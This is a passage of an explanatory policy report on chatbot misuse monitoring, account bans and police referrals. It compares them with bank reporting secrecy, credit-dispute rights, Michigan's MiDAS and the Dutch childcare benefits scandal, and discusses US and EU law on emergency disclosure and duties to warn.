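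A monitor could come closer to what the ban covers if it inferred the chemist's age, nationality and personality from her writing, predicted that she would build a weapon, and sent that prediction to the police because the law required it. The published designs do not work this way, but a broad reporting law could give companies a reason to build a monitor like this.

### Changes in the EU, the UK and California

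The EU may soon change some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other laws to reduce costs for businesses (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The GDPR changes are still only a proposal. National governments agreed their position on October 21, 2026, and must now negotiate with the European Parliament (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

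The Commission's original text would have narrowed the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that governments rejected that change, although they want new standards for data that replaces names with codes. If the governments prevail, the chemist's scores will remain personal data for the company that holds her account.

Other parts of the Commission's proposal would affect her more:

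- A new exception to Article 9 would cover some sensitive data that remains in an AI system despite efforts to keep it out. This could make it easier to score the chat about her medicine.
- Companies could use automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if a person could have made them instead. That would strengthen the defence of an automatic ban.
- Companies could refuse some requests for data if people made them for purposes unrelated to data protection. A company might use this against a user who mainly wanted her account back.

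Supporters present the package as a simplification. The Austrian privacy group noyb argues in its *AI* (2026) that the governments' version creates "massive loopholes for AI". Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that a European Trade Union Institute study found the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work, so limiting such requests could matter to banned chatbot users too.

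If the chemist lived in Belfast, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 would apply. Its relaxed rule on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Companies can now make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell the people affected, let them respond and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, so her remark about her medicine could still matter. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", which should cover bans that a reviewer approves without reading the chats.

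The same Act lets companies process data to prevent crime without weighing the user's interests each time. But a company that relies on this legal ground can't let software alone make a significant decision. To ban the chemist, it would have to involve a person in the decision or use another legal ground, such as ordinary legitimate interests.

From January 2027, new California rules on automated decisions require businesses to offer notice, access to information and, in many cases, a way to opt out. The rules cover decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Losing a chatbot account is not on the list, so the rules would not entitle the chemist to an explanation of her ban even if she lived in San Francisco. They could apply if an employer used an automated misuse score to dismiss her.

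## What fraud detection shows about secrecy, error and repair

A company that tells a banned user what gave them away may help a real attacker avoid detection next time. Banks and lenders have faced this problem for decades. Under US law, a bank that reports a customer's suspicious payment to the government must hide the report from the customer, but a lender that rejects someone because of a credit report must tell them so. The applicant can then dispute the information in the credit report. Benefit systems in Michigan and the Netherlands show what can happen when officials accuse people of fraud without properly explaining why.

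### Why banks keep their reports secret

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a US bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 to the Treasury Department if it has reason to suspect money laundering or certain other offences. It must also report a payment that is out of character for the customer if it can find no reasonable explanation. The bank normally has 30 days to file the report. A report is not a finding of guilt, and FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, describes them as "generally" unproven in *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010).

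The bank may not tell the customer that it has filed a report, and must refuse to produce one in a private lawsuit. It also may not disclose that it has not filed one. For example, if a court asked for a bank's papers on three companies and the bank had reported only the first, handing over papers that showed it had not reported the other two would imply that it had reported the first.

FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four other regulators, gives three reasons for keeping these reports secret. A warned suspect could undermine an investigation, banks might become less willing to report, and the people who file reports could be in danger. These reasons are sensible, but the statement doesn't estimate how often these harms occur.

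The harm falls on customers with an innocent explanation. Suppose a baker sells her delivery van for $9,000 in cash and deposits the money. If the bank reports the deposit without asking her, she never gets the chance to show the bill of sale. The bank keeps its copy of the report for five years, and the law protects it from liability for reporting her and for not telling her. No one will discover the mistake unless the bank or an investigator happens to look into it.

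### What banks can say when they close an account

FinCEN and the other regulators confirmed in their September 2026 statement that the secrecy rules allow a bank to tell a customer it is closing an account over suspected fraud. The bank may also discuss the dates, amounts and parties involved, and ask what a payment was for. It may do all of this even if a well-informed customer could guess that it had filed a report.

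However, as the law firm Sidley points out, the statement leaves each bank to decide whether to explain anything, and how. Other US rules adopted in 2026 stop three regulators from pushing banks to drop customers over their political or religious views, but those rules do not give customers a right to an explanation.

The UK has gone further, and for contracts made since late April 2026 it generally requires payment providers to give 90 days' notice and a specific written reason before closing an account. The exceptions include suspected serious crime, so an innocent customer whom the bank suspects may still get no explanation, even though that customer probably needs one most.

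It is hard to know how many account closures are mistakes. Only people who think it worthwhile complain, and a bank that never asks about a payment may never learn that the payment was legitimate. The appeal figures for chatbot bans have the same weakness.

The banking rule gives little support to an AI company that refuses to explain a ban. It prohibits a bank from revealing that it has told the authorities, but the bank can still discuss the conduct that worried it.

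### What lenders must tell people they reject

The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs the files that credit agencies and similar firms keep on people. Anyone who refuses a person a loan or takes another adverse action because of such a file must tell the person and name the agency that supplied it. If a credit score contributed, the notice must include the score and the main factors that lowered it. The person then has 60 days to ask for a free copy of the file.

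The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets out what a consumer reporting agency must do when a person disputes information in their file. The agency must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, and consider what the person sends. It must correct or delete anything wrong and delete anything it can't verify. It then has five business days to send the results in writing. If the person asks, it must also tell companies that recently received the wrong information.

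This rule helps people keep their files accurate. It also helps lenders, since a false record can lead them to reject a good customer. It works because the person in the file often knows things the agency doesn't. In a 2012 study of 1,001 consumers, the US Federal Trade Commission found that about one in five had an error that a credit agency corrected after a dispute. About one in 20 had an error serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan.

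The Act wouldn't normally cover a chatbot company that bans someone based on its own monitoring, because no outside agency has supplied a report. But the Act's rule on unverifiable information would be useful there. Anthropic may keep a flagged chat for two years and its safety score for seven. Under a similar rule, the company would have to delete a disputed score once the chat was deleted and nobody could check the score.

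The law also covers frivolous disputes, which would concern any company that receives hundreds of thousands of appeals. A credit agency may drop a dispute it reasonably considers frivolous, but within five business days it must give its reasons and say what information it would need to investigate.

### How Michigan accused people of fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, a computer system that compared benefit claims with employers' wage records, going back several years. Until August 2015, the system could find people guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case.

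One fault was how MiDAS used wage records. If an employer reported only a quarterly total, MiDAS divided it equally among the 13 weeks, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explains. Suppose a waiter earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost his job, and claimed benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would record earnings of $500 in every week and flag him for lying, even though he had truthfully reported earning nothing since he lost his job.

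The system then sent a questionnaire to the person's online account. In an early ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the same court summarised the plaintiffs' allegations about this step. They said one question was whether they had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits, but the questionnaire did not include the agency's reasons for suspecting them. They also said that some people never saw it because they had stopped using their accounts after their benefits ended, and that anyone who failed to reply within ten days was guilty by default.

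The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount. If the waiter had received $2,400, he would have owed $12,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Government Technology reported that some of those falsely accused also faced criminal charges.

People had 30 days to appeal, but appealing on time did not always stop the agency from collecting. In December 2014 it told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It cancelled the finding that September and returned his money (Michigan Supreme Court, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2022).

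### What the reviews found

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The review covered about 22,000 cases, all of which the computer had decided alone, according to the Associated Press (2017).

The final review covered more cases and found a somewhat lower error rate. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), staff re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. They reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had referred to an investigator. In total, they reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%.

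The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they should not have, but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the wage records had been misleading. An earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covered about 14,000 cases that had involved staff and traced 72% of the reversals to the averaging of wages.

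So the system was often right that someone had been overpaid but wrong about why. A claimant who misunderstood a form can leave the same record as one who lied on it. A probe's score likewise does not establish a user's intent.

The review also shows that a low appeal rate is weak evidence that findings are correct. Appeals had settled only 4,955 other fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the combined total. Anyone who assumed that the people who had not appealed were guilty would have missed about 44,000 wrong findings. The same caution applies to Anthropic's bans, only about 3.5% of which lead to an appeal.

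Involving staff was not enough to prevent mistakes either. Nearly half of the investigators' findings were still wrong. These were reversed less often, but the investigators' cases may have been different to begin with.

Michigan had a financial incentive to find fraud, whereas an AI company loses a subscription when it bans a paying customer. The Michigan agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to *UIA to refund $20.8M*, published by the Small Business Association of Michigan.

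### How long repair took in Michigan

The agency stopped computer-only fraud findings in August 2015, and an agreement in a federal lawsuit made its reforms binding in 2017. Michigan also passed a law barring fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. After the final review, the agency began refunding $20.8 million.

Compensation took much longer. Bauserman and others sued in 2015. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people whose money the agency first took on or after March 9, 2015, which excluded many of those accused earlier. In 2022 it ruled by four votes to three that people could seek damages from the state for a breach of their right to due process. Two of the dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older balancing test and denied damages in this case.

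The state settled for $20 million three months later (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022). A judge approved the settlement in January 2024. The lawyers had heard from 9,989 people who thought they might qualify, but only a little over 3,000 will share the money, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*. That averages less than $6,700 each, before any legal fees.

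The federal lawsuit against individual officials went worse for the plaintiffs. In 2023 an appeals court held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (published on FindLaw) that two supervisors were immune. The evidence showed that the agency had sent each of the four remaining plaintiffs notices naming the employer and the period in dispute, and that they could have appealed before losing any money. The court held that no earlier case had clearly made this process unlawful, but did not decide whether it was adequate.

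Michigan launched a new unemployment system on November 9, 2026 (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*), more than 11 years after the computer-only findings ended.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, employees checked the flagged cases, but the outcome was still disastrous. The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013, it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these staff received no explanation for a high score.

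One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this discriminatory and unlawful, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other uses of nationality data. Nationality affected only which applications staff checked, but that alone can cause more wrongful rejections in one group than another. Suppose staff check 10% of innocent Dutch applicants and 20% of innocent foreign ones, and wrongly reject 5% of those they check in each group. Innocent foreign applicants would then be wrongly rejected twice as often, even though staff treated every file they checked alike.

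Apart from the model, the authority also investigated childminding agencies and treated the parents who used them as suspects. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority for stopping payments to 232 families in one such investigation.

Much of the harm came from how the authority then recovered money. If parents couldn't document a small part of their childcare costs, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €12,000 and lacked proof of a €300 payment could owe all of it back. The authority also refused ordinary payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

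Secrecy made these decisions harder to challenge. When some parents finally received their files in 2019, officials had blacked out most of the pages. The scandal came to light largely because parents, a lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament persisted. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 found violations of fundamental principles of the rule of law, and blamed lawmakers and judges as well as tax officials. The government resigned the following month.

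Parents the state recognises as victims receive at least €30,000. Those with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, but many have waited years for one. A flat payment reaches people quickly but can't reflect what each family lost.

### Whether giving reasons helps offenders

These cases suggest that the risk of explaining a decision depends on what the explanation contains, though they don't show how many offenders escaped because they were given one. Michigan could have told the waiter that, according to its records, he had earned $500 in a particular week, and he could have replied with his last payslip. A claimant who really had been working that week already knew it, so he would have learned little from the message except that the agency had checked.

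Explaining how the detection works is more useful to an offender. Under credit law, a rejected borrower learns the main factors behind a low score but not the formula. Telling someone that the police have a report about them carries a different risk, because they may destroy evidence or flee. That risk justifies keeping the report secret, at least for a time.

Chatbot companies have a stronger case for withholding details than the Michigan agency did, because an attacker can reword a request in seconds, while a benefit claimant can't change last year's wages. The case is weaker when the system has already refused the request, since naming that conversation in a ban notice gives the attacker little new information. A notice would reveal more if the company had flagged the conversation silently, but the company could still name the conversation and the rule while withholding the score and the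 passage that raised it.

### Where the comparison with fraud breaks down

Banks often find out later whether a transaction was fraudulent. If a bank approves a charge on a stolen card, the cardholder will probably notice and complain. The bank can then count the frauds it missed and use them to improve its system. Misuse monitoring mostly lacks this advantage, because an AI company seldom hears what a user did with an answer.

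| Decision | What can later show whether it was right | How an innocent person can clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Declined card payment | The cardholder confirms or denies making it | Often by answering a message, within minutes |
| Michigan fraud finding | Weekly wage records, though they reveal little about intent | An appeal within 30 days, if the notice arrived |
| Suspicious activity report | A criminal investigation, if there is one | No direct way, because the customer doesn't know about it |
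| Chatbot ban | Usually only the conversation and the account's history | An appeal, perhaps without knowing which conversation to explain |

Companies sometimes defend automated flags by comparing them to card fraud checks, which people tolerate because mistakes are quick to fix. The comparison is reasonable for a refused request, which the user can rephrase, but not for a ban that takes weeks to overturn. A hidden flag on an account is more like a bank's secret report on a customer, because in both cases the person can't correct a suspicion they don't know about.

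Supporters of monitoring can fairly say that both scandals involved governments taking money from people who badly needed it, and that an activation probe has little in common with a wage formula. They can also point to bank reporting as proof that lawmakers accept some secrecy to protect investigations. Critics can fairly reply that the Michigan agency and the Dutch tax authority also believed they were catching cheats, and that simple faults went on for years because the people who could have pointed them out didn't know what they were accused of.

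Michigan found most of its mistakes by reopening cases that nobody had appealed, and an AI company could do the same with a random sample of bans. Reviewing 1,000 bans at half an hour each would take one person about three months. If 50 turned out to be wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 4% and 6.5%. Reviewers often wouldn't be able to tell what a user intended, but they could at least check whether the conversation broke the rule.

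## When a company reports a flagged user to the police

In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of a user who had been discussing gun violence, but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a Florida woman to the police after she allegedly told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge.

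In both cases, software flagged the conversations and people at each company then read them. The companies differed over whether to involve the police, a choice that American law mostly leaves to them.

No public source connects the Florida or Tumbler Ridge flag to an activation probe. The Florida arrest report describes monitoring for key phrases and threatening content. OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge account more than a year before it introduced activation classifiers, and the company's documents do not describe using these classifiers to find threats of violence.

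### Tumbler Ridge and Florida

OpenAI's staff reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account and decided that it did not show a credible and imminent plan, the company's standard for a police report. Cheon and colleagues conclude that the outcome depended on where OpenAI had set that threshold, since the company had already found the conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

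The decision may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. The reviewers had to compare this account with others that contained violent writing, most of which presumably belonged to people who never hurt anyone. But the suspension only removed the owner's access to the chatbot. If the owner was dangerous, someone else had to act, and nobody outside the company knew about the account.

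The Florida case moved much faster. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that the woman allegedly wrote on September 26 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and said the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages. They were severe enough to go to human reviewers, who reported them. By September 30 prosecutors had filed a charge, which remains an allegation. The sheriff says she told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for November 2.

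Sending a written threat is a second-degree felony in Florida, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, as Wilkins (2026) notes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*. The law covers threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". In *Felony or free speech*, McArthur (2022) found that it had led to the arrest of at least two dozen children in one Florida county since the start of 2020.

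Lawyers could dispute whether a message to Claude fits that wording. Prosecutors can point out that Anthropic's policies allow employees to read flagged chats, so another person might well see the message. The defence can reply that she was writing to software and had no reader in mind. The US Supreme Court also held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that a person can be punished for a threat only if they at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take it as one. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a diary may not have considered that anyone else would read the message.

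Anthropic could have been right to report her even if she is acquitted. A person who names a target and then mentions a new gun may be dangerous without having committed a crime.

### San Francisco and South Korea

Anthropic had made a similar report a few weeks earlier. On a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the next Tuesday and banned the account, according to a San Francisco Standard report summarised in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson called this "our safeguards process working as intended". The man told the newspaper he had been joking, and by September 4 police had neither arrested nor charged him.

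More than three days passed between the message and the report, which is a long time if Anthropic thought an attack was about to happen. The company may not have noticed the message until later, or may have spent the weekend investigating, but it doesn't publish how quickly its reviewers work.

Anthropic also declined to show the police the messages, citing internal policy. Boguslaw, a reporter, criticises the company in the magazine The American Prospect for reporting a user's speech and then withholding the evidence. The criticism is only partly fair. Withholding the full conversation protects private matters unrelated to the threat, and police can ask a judge for a warrant if they need more. But until they have one, they must judge how serious the threat is from the company's description, which can easily leave out a joking tone.

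In the most recent case, a man in South Korea told Claude on November 24 that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by courier. Anthropic gave the conversation and his user information to the FBI, which alerted the Korean police, according to Global Times' *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026). The police traced him through his IP address and went to his home on December 2, with a special unit standing by, but found nothing dangerous. He said he had been angry about the AI's answers and was joking, and the police did not open a formal case. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes the visit as a raid.

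Anthropic was the threatened party in two of these three referrals. It has good reason to take such threats seriously, since days after the August messages, security guards reportedly stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed. But a company is not an impartial judge of threats against its own staff, and it may report an angry customer more readily when the anger is directed at its executives. The sheriff's office in the Florida case had a similar conflict of interest, because it was both the alleged target and the agency that made the arrest.

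Two of the three users said they were joking, and the third said she was keeping a diary. People who intend violence might say the same, so these explanations don't show that Anthropic was wrong. Three cases also don't show how often its referrals are mistaken, because the public learns only of referrals that reach the press.

### OpenAI's looser threshold

OpenAI changed its rules after Tumbler Ridge. In August 2025 it had said it might tell the police if human reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". In February 2026 it told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible. It explained in a public notice in April that it may now report a user even if they have not explicitly discussed the target, means or timing of an attack.

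The new rule should catch more attackers, but it will also send the police to more people who would never have attacked anyone. Suppose OpenAI's staff review 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of the owners will later attack someone. A strict rule leads to 100 reports, four of them about attackers. A looser rule leads to 1,000 reports, seven of them about attackers. The 900 extra reports identify three more attackers, along with 897 people who would not have attacked anyone, or about 300 such people for each additional attacker.

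These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones. Whether such reports are worthwhile depends heavily on what the police do. If officers visit for a calm conversation, a chance to prevent a school shooting could justify 300 visits. The visits do much more harm if some of them involve armed officers or end in a felony charge for the user's words alone.

Cheon and colleagues would keep the stricter rule with one exception. They would allow a report without a known target or date if the conversation shows concrete preparation, such as buying a gun for an attack, and a person confirms that the user has real intent and the ability to act on it. For anything short of that, they prefer warnings, account restrictions and referrals to counselling. Their exception is easier to defend than OpenAI's flexible wording because it requires other evidence in place of the missing details. It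 would have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooter only if the chats described preparations as well as violence.

### Eight criteria for a police referral

The exception is part of a wider set of criteria. Cheon and colleagues derived most of them from three sets of American rules on breaking confidentiality to prevent violence: the federal rules for medical records and for stored electronic communications, and California's rules for psychotherapists. A report that fails a "required" criterion is unjustified, while one that fails a "presumptive" criterion needs an exception that the company has published in advance.

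| Criterion | What it asks for | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A risk of serious harm to life or physical safety | Required |
| Imminence | The harm is about to happen | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | It is apparent which person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive |
| Judgment | A person decides, based on facts in the conversation, and the company publishes in advance which facts matter | Required |
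| Recipient | Police hear about risks to others, while self-harm goes to crisis services | Recommended |
| Minimal information | The company says what kinds of information it shares and shares only what is necessary | Required |
| Later use | The state separately controls use of the conversation to punish the user for writing it | Recommended, for the state |
| Notice | The company publishes its procedure in advance and tells the user about a report once the danger has passed | Required in advance, recommended afterwards |

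The criterion on later use would matter most to the woman in Florida, because it separates passing on her messages to prevent a shooting from using them to convict her of making a threat. Cheon and colleagues suggest that a court should approve the second use separately. Evidence that a user had committed some other crime would go through the ordinary procedures.

They then checked 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, collected in October 2026. Three of the researchers independently judged each company on eight criteria. These left out later use, which is up to the state, and counted the two kinds of notice separately. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments, and the majority decided the rest. This agreement shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but not that the criteria are the right ones.

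None of the six companies published the specific facts that would lead it to report a user to the police, and none promised to tell users after reporting them. Five do promise, with exceptions, to tell users when a government requests their data. A user is therefore more likely to learn that the police asked for a conversation than that the company shared it without being asked.

OpenAI had the most detailed rules. It was the only company to limit referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety, describe the steps from detection to report, and say that people review the cases and that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Anthropic reserves the right in its terms to report users "at our sole discretion", and its privacy policy covers serious harm to property as well as to people.

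OpenAI's safety notice limits police referrals to imminent danger, but its privacy policy allows sharing with governments for much broader reasons, including to protect the company's property. If the privacy policy takes precedence, none of the six companies limits referrals to imminent danger. OpenAI could settle this by stating in the privacy policy that the safety notice governs police reports.

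OpenAI has more specific rules for alerting a user's trusted contact than for reporting a user to the police. Users can name a contact whom OpenAI may alert about self-harm. The company says that a trained person reviews every alert before it goes out, that it aims to do so within an hour, and that the alert contains no chat transcript.

### Emergency disclosure in US law

The main American law on disclosing private messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally forbids email providers and similar services from handing over the contents of messages. But a provider may give them to the authorities if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay". The Act does not require providers to make such reports, so OpenAI did not break it by not reporting the Tumbler Ridge account.

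Another exception covers messages that a provider obtained "inadvertently" and that appear to concern a crime. A company that screens every conversation would have difficulty arguing that it found a threat inadvertently. A third exception lets a provider disclose messages to protect its own rights or property, which might apply if a user threatens to bomb its headquarters.

Courts have not settled whether the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people or that store and process customers' data. For the second kind, the ban on disclosure applies only if the provider has no authority to access the contents for other purposes. Chatbot companies usually give themselves that authority, for example to train models. A company could therefore argue that the ban doesn't apply to it and that it can report users without an emergency. Users would then have only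 the limits in the company's own policies, if there are any.

### Mandatory reports and the father whom Google reported

American law requires a provider that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards the information to the police. This duty applies even when no harm is imminent, but companies don't have to search for the material. A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. The law also protects companies from most lawsuits over their reports.

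A case Kashmir Hill covered in the New York Times in August 2022 shows how reporting a user to the police can go wrong. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the newspaper called Mark, noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone automatically copied the pictures to his Google account. Two days later Google disabled the account over "harmful content" that might be illegal.

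Google's software could recognise suspected abuse images that nobody had seen before, and a human reviewer checked what it flagged. The company reported Mark, and the San Francisco police obtained his searches, messages, location history and photographs with a warrant. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach Mark to tell him, because Mark had lost his Google email account and phone number. Mark learned about the investigation by post in December 2021, ten months after taking the photographs.

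Google refused to restore the account even after he sent the police report that cleared him. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures, and it had found another video in his account that it considered a problem.

Human review did not prevent the mistake in Mark's case. The reviewer saw his pictures but not the nurse's request, which would have explained them. Someone reviewing a flagged chat has a similar problem if the user is a novelist but has never said so. The police had far more information than Google, but their investigation did not change Google's decision. A company that reports users should at least reconsider its own decision when the police clear them.

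### When a company's search counts as the state's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government, not by private companies. If a company finds something on its own initiative, the police may generally examine it without a warrant, as long as they go no further than the company did. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), after employees of a delivery firm opened a damaged parcel and found white powder.

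When software flags a user, the company may report material that none of its employees has viewed. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software compared hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files, and identified four of Wilson's email attachments as copies of images that an employee had earlier classified as child abuse material. Nobody at Google opened the attachments, but a police agent did, without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that the search was unlawful because the agent had learned more than Google had.

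In *United States v. Maher* (2024), another appeals court agreed on similar facts but let the conviction stand because the police had acted in good faith. Two other appeals courts have allowed such searches, reasoning that a matching hash makes it almost certain what a file contains.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter had matched one of four images attached to an email. An analyst at NCMEC, which receives the reports, opened the email and looked at all four. The court, in an opinion by now-Justice Neil Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was a government body or acted as the government's agent, so its wider search came under the Fourth Amendment.

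No published ruling appears to apply these cases to an activation probe, but they suggest that courts would give little weight to a probe's score by itself. A matching hash shows that a file is almost certainly a copy of one that a person has already examined, while a probe's score shows only that a text resembles forbidden ones, and most of the texts it flags may be harmless. Even courts that trust hashes would have little reason to treat a score as if someone had read the conversation. If a company sent unread chats to the police because of a score, officers might well need a warrant to read them.

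Human review therefore matters legally as well as practically, because police who read a threat that an employee has already read probably learn nothing more than the company did. This reasoning assumes that the Constitution protects users' expectation of privacy in their chats, which prosecutors could dispute because company policies allow staff to read them.

The government's role also affects whether a scan counts as a government search. Courts have generally treated providers that scan for their own reasons as private parties, even though they must report what they find. A law that required scanning could change that. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches because federal rules strongly encouraged the tests. A legal duty to monitor every chat for threats might therefore help defendants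 challenge the resulting evidence.

### The European duty to report

European law gives companies less choice. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are "likely to take place", and the danger need not be imminent.

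It is unclear whether chatbots are hosting services. If ChatGPT is one, OpenAI could be legally required to report a user in Dublin who writes what the Tumbler Ridge shooter wrote, even if it sees no imminent plan. Its reviewers would only have to suspect that a violent crime was likely. Yet Cheon and colleagues found no company document saying that referral criteria vary by country.

Article 18 requires a company to report the information only once the company is "aware" of it. A high score that nobody has looked at would probably not count as awareness, though no court appears to have decided this. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, and its introductory text says it provides no legal basis for profiling users to find possible offences.

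### Proposals for a duty to warn

Some lawyers want the United States to create a duty based on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at Berkeley that he intended to kill a woman who was easy to identify. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

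Lior, writing on the website Lawfare in April 2026, suggests that AI companies could owe a narrow version of this duty, which courts would apply case by case. The duty would give companies a reason to act on the clearest threats, and bereaved families a way to hold them responsible when they don't. *Tarasoff* also shows that telling the police may not be enough, which supports warning the potential victim as well.

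But a therapist knows the patient, is trained to assess danger and can ask more questions at the next appointment, while a company's reviewer has only a transcript. Therapists' duties also usually depend on an identifiable victim, so a similar rule for companies might not cover a user who writes about shooting people without identifying a target.

Duties to warn can also backfire. In a 2014 study comparing American states, the economist Griffin Edwards found that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients were associated with about 5% more homicides. Patients may stop talking about violent thoughts if they expect to be reported, or therapists may avoid dangerous patients. Other differences between the states could explain the result, and the study was not about chatbots. It is still a reason to doubt that a stricter duty would necessarily save lives, especially since some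 users confide in chatbots because nobody else is listening.

New York University's Center on Tech Policy proposes a more limited framework, which the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises (the title refers to the American numbers for crisis support and emergencies). A company would refer "credible, specific, and imminent threats" to the authorities after human review. It would have discretion over content that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct people in crisis to 988. Companies would have to publish and follow a policy for escalating threats, but would have no general duty to monitor.

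Requiring companies to publish and follow a policy would address the gap that Cheon and colleagues found, and not requiring them to monitor users avoids much of the constitutional problem. The framework would do less for a case like Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's staff did not find a credible and imminent plan, so OpenAI would still have decided whether to report. A company could also satisfy the law with a vague policy unless the law specified what the policy had to contain.

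Canada's Bill C-34 relies more on penalties, and its critics reasonably fear that these will make companies report too many people. If a law punishes companies for missing threats but not for wrongly reporting people, a company's safest choice is to report anyone who seems alarming. Lawmakers could reduce this pressure by protecting companies that follow a sound published procedure from fines for misjudging one user, whether or not they reported that user.

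California and New York require operators of companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing relationships, to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, including directing them to crisis services. These laws don't require operators to call the police. They are a better model for self-harm than for threats against others, because a helpline can't protect someone the user is determined to harm.

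Any of these proposals would be easier to judge if companies published how many people they refer to the police and, where the police tell them, how many of those cases led to charges and how many the police closed after finding no danger. According to the Tom's Hardware article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from law enforcement, but it leaves out reports Anthropic makes on its own initiative.

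## Whether less intrusive monitoring would be enough

A company can refuse a dangerous request without recording who made it, but it needs to keep some records to notice a person who spreads a harmful project over many conversations or accounts. Milder monitoring would give up a lot of safety if much of the worst misuse is spread out this way, but if little of it is, a company could delete most of its records with little loss of safety.

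Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that linking conversations matters, but neither has published figures to support this. Both have agreed to keep less data about some business customers but have made no similar offer to ordinary users.

### How much depends on linking flags

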